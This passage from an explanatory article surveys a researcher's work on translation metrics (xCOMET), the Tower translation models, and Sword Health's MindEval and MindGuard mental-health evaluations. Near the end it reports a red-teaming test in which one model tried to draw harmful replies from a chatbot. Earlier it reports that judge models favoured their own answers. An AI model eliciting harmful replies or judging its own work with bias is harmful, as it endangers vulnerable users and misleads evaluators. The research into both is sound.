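A translation with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 5 + 2 = 7, so its span score is (25 − 7)/25 = 0.72. Five major errors bring the score to zero. The formula doesn't account for length, so the same three errors lower the score equally in a ten-word sentence and a fifty-word one.

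The final score is a weighted sum of four scores. The source-only score counts for 1/9, the reference-only score for 1/3, the score that uses both for 1/3 and the span score for 2/9. In the example, if the first three were 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75, the final score would be about 0.73.

So the marked errors directly determine only part of the score, and the rest comes from a separate output of the same network. In XXL, the span score correlates at 0.77 to 0.82 with the other three scores, although the training doesn't explicitly tie them together. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the shared network aligns them. The spans are therefore a good guide to the score, but a translation can still lose points for something that xCOMET doesn't mark.

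The researchers tested xCOMET on 2022 news translations from Chinese into English and from English into German and Russian. In the table, correlation means the Pearson correlation with human scores for single sentences. System accuracy is how often a metric scores the better of two translation systems higher.

| Metric | Correlation | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.507 | 0.746 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.509 | 0.759 |
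| MetricX | 0.598 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4 | 0.427 | 0.825 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.607 | 0.778 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.609 | 0.819 |
| xCOMET-XXL, span score only | 0.525 | 0.810 |

MetricX, a Google metric, had won the 2022 metrics competition. xCOMET's lead over it on single sentences was small, and MetricX was ahead for Chinese–English. GPT-4 was slightly better at ranking whole systems. The last row matters most for Guerreiro's purpose, because a score computed only from visible errors beat COMET-22 on both measures.

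The spans were much less exact. Measured character by character against human marks, XXL had an F1 score of 0.280, compared with 0.262 for GPT-4 as of October 2023. Without a reference, XXL fell to 0.255. Some of the shortfall may be due to the human marks, since annotators often disagree about which words are wrong. In the 2022 Yoruba data, for instance, Zerva and colleagues measured an agreement of only 0.38, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

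For a stress test, the researchers took translations in which xCOMET had found no errors and damaged them in five ways. These are the percentages of damaged translations that still looked free of errors to the metric:

| Damage | Chinese–English, XL | Chinese–English, XXL | Hebrew–English, XL | Hebrew–English, XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | 3.66 | 10.7 | 6.15 | 7.35 |
| Negation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.89 | 4.90 |
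| Words replaced by a language model | 5.01 | 17.0 | 4.78 | 3.92 |
| Changed number | 3.19 | 2.88 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Changed name | 3.66 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 7.01 |

Errors in numbers and negation, which COMET had handled poorly, were now among the easiest to catch. The larger model was not reliably better at catching errors, and it missed 17% of the replaced words in Chinese–English. In rare cases, introducing an error raised the sentence score, usually by less than a point out of 100.

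xCOMET-XXL also did well on the 3,415 German–English translations from Guerreiro's hallucination research. It gave over 90% of the fully detached hallucinations a score below 10 out of 100. Its AUROC for all hallucinations was 89.0%, and it rose to 90.2% without the reference, probably because a hallucination can share some words with the reference by accident. That is still just below LaBSE's 91.7%. XXL was weaker than XL on repetitive output, at 84.4% to 92.2%, even though both had trained on artificial repetitions.

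### Prizes and the organisers' side

Guerreiro's teams won several WMT prizes with these models, and his CV describes the 2022 result as "winners on all tracks". The organisers' findings support this for the multilingual rankings, which average over languages, but other teams won some individual language pairs.

| Year and task | Overall result | Individual language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, sentence scores | First | Best in 6 of 9 |
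| 2022, word labels | First | Best in 5 of 9 |
| 2022, explainable QE | First | Best in 7 of 9 |
| 2022, critical errors without special training data | Only entrant | Only entrant in both |
| 2023, sentence scores | First | Best or joint best in 5 of 8 |
| 2023, word labels | First | Best or joint best in 4 of 5 |
| 2023, error spans | First | Best in 2 of 3 |

In its 2022 paper, the team claims the best results for "almost all language pairs", which overstates its results in the sentence and word tasks. In explainable QE, three of its seven wins were too narrow to be statistically clear. Another team, KU X Upstage, won the critical error task for systems allowed to use special training data. Rei and colleagues report that their attention method had the best results in the restricted track of the 2021 explainable QE competition, held at a different workshop, Eval4NLP.

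Sources disagree about the team's scores for the 2023 error span prize. The organisers describe its main entry as xCOMET and give the F1 score as 0.220, but in *Scaling up CometKiwi*, Rei and colleagues list 0.220 for GPT-4 and 0.218 for xCOMET. Either score would have beaten the runner-up's 0.165. Rei and colleagues also found GPT-4 slow, expensive and sensitive to the examples in its prompt.

By 2023 Guerreiro was helping to run the competition as well as entering it. Codalab's *QE shared task 2023 Task 1* (2023) lists him as an organiser, and he co-wrote the organisers' findings in 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition added a test for hallucinations, built with the detection procedure from his study of multilingual models. His team's entry had an AUROC above 97% in all eight language pairs, but it missed a German translation that repeated "Bett" (bed) over and over.

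*Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Blain, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) states that the organisers from Unbabel and the University of Surrey competed without early access to the test sets or inside information. Blain, Zerva and colleagues also released the human labels and the best entries, so other researchers can check the rankings.

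## What has he built at Unbabel and Sword Health?

Guerreiro joined Unbabel as a research scientist in July 2023, while he was still a doctoral student. He had already written papers and competition entries with its staff. At Unbabel he worked on ways of checking translations and, increasingly, on language models that translate. He probably moved to Sword Health between June and November 2025. The paper on Tower+, a model family that Unbabel released that June, lists Unbabel as his employer, but a November paper on mental health chatbots lists only Sword Health. Neither the exact date of the move nor his job title at Sword Health appears to be public.

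Four of his five co-authors on the November paper had also worked with him on translation. Ricardo Rei is now head of AI research at Sword Health, according to the company's profile *Ricardo Rei*, and Pombal, another former Unbabel researcher, gives his title as senior research scientist. António Farinhas came from Instituto de Telecomunicações, according to his company profile, *António Farinhas*. The fourth, Pedro Henrique Martins, was at Unbabel when he worked on Tower.

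### Tower

Besides translating, a translation company may correct the source text first, find names so that it can hide personal data, and repair the translation afterwards. In early 2024 closed models such as GPT-4 could do all of this, while open models did well only when developers specialised them in one task. In *Tower*, Alves, Pombal and colleagues (2024) set out to build an open model for the whole process. Duarte Alves, José Pombal and Guerreiro contributed equally.

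They started with Llama 2, which had been trained on relatively little non-English text, and trained it further on 20 billion tokens in English, German, French, Dutch, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Korean, Russian and Chinese. Two thirds of this was ordinary web text and one third was sentences paired with their translations. The team used CometKiwi to filter out poor pairs. On eight graphics processors, this stage took 10 days for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter model.

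The team then trained both models to follow instructions, using a dataset called TowerBlocks. It covers translation, correcting machine translations, recognizing names, general conversation and computer code. The team filtered this data with xCOMET, one of Guerreiro's metrics for judging translations, and removed reference translations that scored below 0.85.

These are the COMET-22 scores, multiplied by 100, that Alves and colleagues reported on two test sets:

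| Model | FLORES-200, out of English | FLORES-200, into English | WMT 2023, out of English | WMT 2023, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.13 | 88.42 | 86.01 | 83.69 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.95 | 88.14 | 85.56 | 83.48 |
| Tower, 13 billion | 88.88 | 88.47 | 85.14 | 83.18 |
| Tower, 7 billion | 88.51 | 88.27 | 84.28 | 82.77 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 87.82 | 88.19 | 82.95 | 82.56 |
| NLLB, 54 billion | 86.79 | 87.95 | 78.60 | 79.06 |

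The larger Tower model beat open models several times its size and came close to GPT-4. It fell further behind GPT-4 on long sentences, probably because its training examples were mostly short. Of the other tasks, Tower was much better than GPT-4 at recognising names (an F1 score of 74.7 against 59.9) but worse at repairing another system's translations.

Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024) later built xTower from Tower to explain marked errors in plain language and then suggest a corrected translation. The model connects Tower with Guerreiro's research on error spans.

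### Tower v2 at WMT 2024

For the 2024 WMT translation competition, the team enlarged Tower to 70 billion parameters, added languages and used several quality signals to choose among possible translations. *Tower v2* (Rei, Pombal and colleagues, 2024) reported that the system outperformed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the translation service DeepL, even with 7 billion parameters.

Automatic scores are weak support for such a claim, because a system that selects translations with quality metrics will tend to score well on similar metrics. Slator's *It's LLMs vs. MT Again in WMT24 Preliminary Results* reported that the organisers' preliminary ranking averaged two metrics, one of which was a version of CometKiwi.

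In the final evaluation, professional annotators marked error spans in the translations. It covered 11 language pairs and included eight large language models and four online translation services alongside the competitors' systems (Kocmi, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Tower v2 ranked first in 8 of the 11 pairs, according to the team's later paper on Tower+. This is a very good result, but it doesn't establish everything in the team's claim. Systems can share first place when they are too close to separate. The entry was also the 70-billion-parameter model, so the human ranking doesn't cover the small one.

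### Tower+

Specialising in translation had made Tower v2 bad at almost everything else. In a test of difficult user requests in five languages, a judge model rated its answers above those of a standard comparison model only 4% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. Following instructions matters in translation too, because a client may want dates in a certain format or particular terms from a glossary. In one test of translation with such instructions, two other specialised models, ALMA-R and GemmaX, could translate the texts only after the researchers had removed the extra instructions.

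Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tower+*, tried to keep both kinds of ability. Their training had four stages:

- They continued the training of an existing open model on 32 billion tokens in 27 languages and dialects, including a small share of instructions.
- They trained it on 1.3 million examples of instructions and answers, of which only about 22% involved translation.
- They showed it pairs of better and worse answers. Some pairs consisted of a Tower v2 translation and a professional linguist's correction of it.
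- They rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as a translation with every date in the requested format.

In the table, "chat" is the share of wins in the test of user requests, and "instructions" is a separate score for following precise instructions. The translation columns give xCOMET scores, multiplied by 100, for 7 widely used languages and for all 24 target languages and variants.

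| Model | Chat | Instructions | Translation, 7 | Translation, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.0 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 50.0 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 76.6 |
| Tower v2, 70 billion | 4.0 | 51.2 | 86.4 | 83.7 |
| Tower+, 72 billion | 54.5 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Tower+, 9 billion | 33.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Tower+, 2 billion | 6.3 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 79.1 |

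The largest Tower+ model recovered most of the lost general ability without translating noticeably worse. But across all 24 targets, the 9-billion-parameter model translated slightly better than the one eight times its size, probably because it was built on Gemma 2, which handles many languages well, while the larger one was built on Qwen 2.5, which doesn't. Rei and colleagues knew that Llama 3 models translated better than Qwen's but avoided them because of their licence terms.

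The team also tested what each stage contributed. In the 9-billion-parameter model, continued training raised the translation score by 3.3 points across all languages but made the model worse at chat. Training on pairs of answers improved everything. The rewards in the last stage helped the model only with following precise instructions, and that gain disappeared once the researchers removed badly formatted examples from the data.

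The translation scores may slightly overstate Tower+'s quality, because xCOMET is closely related to the metrics used to help select the model's training data. The strongest rivals in the tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also several generations old as of late 2026, so the results don't show that Tower+ can compete with current models. Rei and colleagues expected extra training to help less as open models became better at languages. A better reason to use Tower+ today is probably that a company can run a small model itself at low cost.

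### Related work on translation models

In February 2024 Guerreiro also helped release CroissantLLM, a fully open model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens of English and French data. On his homepage, he marks himself, Manuel Faysse, Patrick Fernandes and Pierre Colombo as equal contributors.

Another project examined a risk in training translation models on preferences. A developer can use a metric to pick the better of two translations, then train the model to make that one more likely. In the Tower paper, Alves and colleagues had noted that ALMA-R, a model trained this way, scored well on learned metrics but surprisingly badly on chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference. They suspected that the training method was the cause.

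*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024, with Guerreiro as last author) compares preference training with ordinary training on good translations. Preference training consistently scored higher on the metric that had chosen the preferences. On other metrics the results were unstable, particularly on those that compare words or characters with a reference translation. Using the model's own translations as training candidates worked about as well as using those of several outside systems, and gave more consistent results.

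*Translate Smart, not Hard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to lower the cost of translation. A small model translates every sentence, a quality estimation metric scores the results, and only sentences with poor scores go to a larger model. This matched the larger model's quality while using it for 30% to 50% of sentences. If the larger model costs ten times as much per sentence and the scoring costs almost nothing, sending it 40% of sentences costs 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 units per sentence instead of 10. The design resembles Guerreiro's earlier DeHallucinator, which also retranslated only suspicious sentences.

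### MindEval

At Sword Health the team applied its experience of automatic evaluation to chatbots that offer mental health support. Most existing tests used multiple-choice questions or scored a single reply. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) designed *MindEval* to score a whole conversation, because a chatbot can give reasonable individual replies and still handle a patient badly.

In MindEval, one language model plays the patient, the model under test plays the clinician, and a third model judges the transcript. The patient model receives a detailed profile and a four-paragraph life story. One profile describes a dental assistant who wakes at three every night, worries about money and is encouraging to others but harsh on himself. The clinician model gets only a summary of the patient and does not receive the scoring guidelines.

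The main test used 50 patients and conversations of 20 turns, which take about 20 minutes when a human plays the patient. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the patient and Claude 4.5 Sonnet the judge. The judge gave each conversation a score from 1 to 6 on five criteria:

- clinical accuracy and competence
- ethical and professional conduct
- assessment of the patient and response to what the patient says
- the therapeutic relationship
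- communication problems typical of AI, such as long-winded or formulaic replies

A score of 3 or 4 means acceptable with notable limitations. The final result is the average over all criteria and conversations.

| Model | Average | Ethics and conduct | AI-specific communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.83 | 4.58 | 3.11 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.76 | 4.53 | 2.96 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.68 | 4.35 | 2.94 |
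| GPT-5 | 3.60 | 4.51 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 3.48 | 4.12 | 2.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.43 | 4.18 | 2.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.35 | 4.01 | 2.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.05 | 3.96 | 2.52 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.86 | 3.95 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2.82 | 3.13 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 2.45 | 2.80 | 1.84 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 2.16 | 2.31 | 1.75 |

All 12 models averaged below 4. Larger models didn't always score higher, and neither did models that reasoned step by step before each reply. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did much worse than the ordinary one. Scores were up to 5% lower with patients who had severe symptoms, and they fell considerably on every criterion when conversations lasted 40 turns. Limiting the clinician to short replies raised the average score but lowered the best scores.

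Psychologists who read some of the conversations complained that the models were too quick to help. One wrote that "the AI kept patients in their comfort zone". Another objected to a model that gave a severely depressed patient four options at once, which could easily overwhelm someone with so little energy.

### Can a model judge therapy?

To check the judge, four psychologists scored 60 conversations, in which three clinician models each spoke to the same 20 simulated patients. Pombal and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

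τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0. The judge's τ with the average psychologist was 0.38, so they agreed on roughly 69% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Between individual psychologists, τ ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. The judge therefore agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other, though neither level of agreement was very high. Pombal and colleagues call the judge's agreement strong, using a standard from machine translation research. At this level of agreement, the scores are better suited to comparing models over many conversations than to assessing a single conversation.

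The choice of judge also affects the rankings. On average, GPT-5 ranked itself 1.58 places higher than the default judge did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself slightly lower. The default judge was also one of the 12 models tested, although it ranked two others above itself. In *Inside MindEval*, a later account of the work, Pombal recommends using judges from several model families and notes that the three judges agreed more with one another than with the psychologists.

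Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues tested this with newer models in *CyclicJudge* (2026). Five models each held MindEval conversations and judged the conversations of all five, this time on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the five judges produced the same ranking, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, but their scores differed widely. GPT-5.2 got 4.51 from Llama 3.3 and 3.39 from Claude. Running more conversations doesn't remove these differences, because a judge that scores half a point too high will keep doing so. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that the differences cancel out, though this can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

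These results support MindEval's rankings more than its absolute scores. The finding that every model scored below 4 depends partly on which model did the scoring. The new results also use a different scale, so they can't show whether chatbots have improved since 2025.

Sword Health researchers later looked for the same bias in judges that answer yes-or-no questions about a response. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which Guerreiro did not co-write, reports that judges favoured their own answers or those of related models even when a program could check the verdict. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

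The simulated patients are another weakness. When given the team's full instructions, they wrote more like ten psychologists playing patients than when given simpler ones. But the psychologists who worked on MindEval found that the simulated patients opened up too quickly and accepted suggestions too easily. In *PSI-Bench* (2026), a broader study of simulated depression patients, mental health professionals similarly criticised conversations that were too polished and turned to solutions too soon. A chatbot may therefore do well on MindEval and still be unable to handle a patient who resists or withdraws.

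MindEval also leaves out imminent self-harm and threats to others, and a conversation of 20 or 40 turns can't show how therapy develops over months. Most importantly, MindEval doesn't measure whether patients get better.

All six authors worked for Sword Health, which had a commercial interest in the subject. The company created MindEval while developing its own mental health models, and Sword Health (2026) promotes a service built on one of them, Phoenix, with a licensed psychologist involved throughout. The published table contains only other developers' models. The team did release its code, instructions and human ratings, which makes the results easier for outsiders to check.

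### MindGuard

Guerreiro was second of nine authors on *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, February 2026), a paper about the emergencies that MindEval leaves out. *MindGuard* presents small models that flag a user's messages when they suggest a risk of self-harm or harm to others. The hard part is distinguishing a crisis from ordinary therapeutic conversation, such as a patient's account of a suicide attempt years ago.

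Ten psychologists created the test data for Sword Health's *MindGuard* paper by playing patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled the messages, although the abstract describes the data as real-world conversations. Only 3.7% of the messages were unsafe, so false alarms matter a great deal. When both were set to catch 90% of unsafe messages, the larger MindGuard model wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe ones, while a general safety model with 120 billion parameters flagged 8.4%. In 1,000 messages with the same mix, both would catch about 33 of the 37 unsafe ones, but MindGuard would raise about 30 false alarms and the general model about 81.

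The team also had another model try to draw harmful replies from a chatbot based on GLM-4.6. The smaller MindGuard model cut the success rate of these attempts from 25.1% to 7.6%. It assesses risk only within a single conversation, so it could miss a patient whose condition worsens gradually across sessions.
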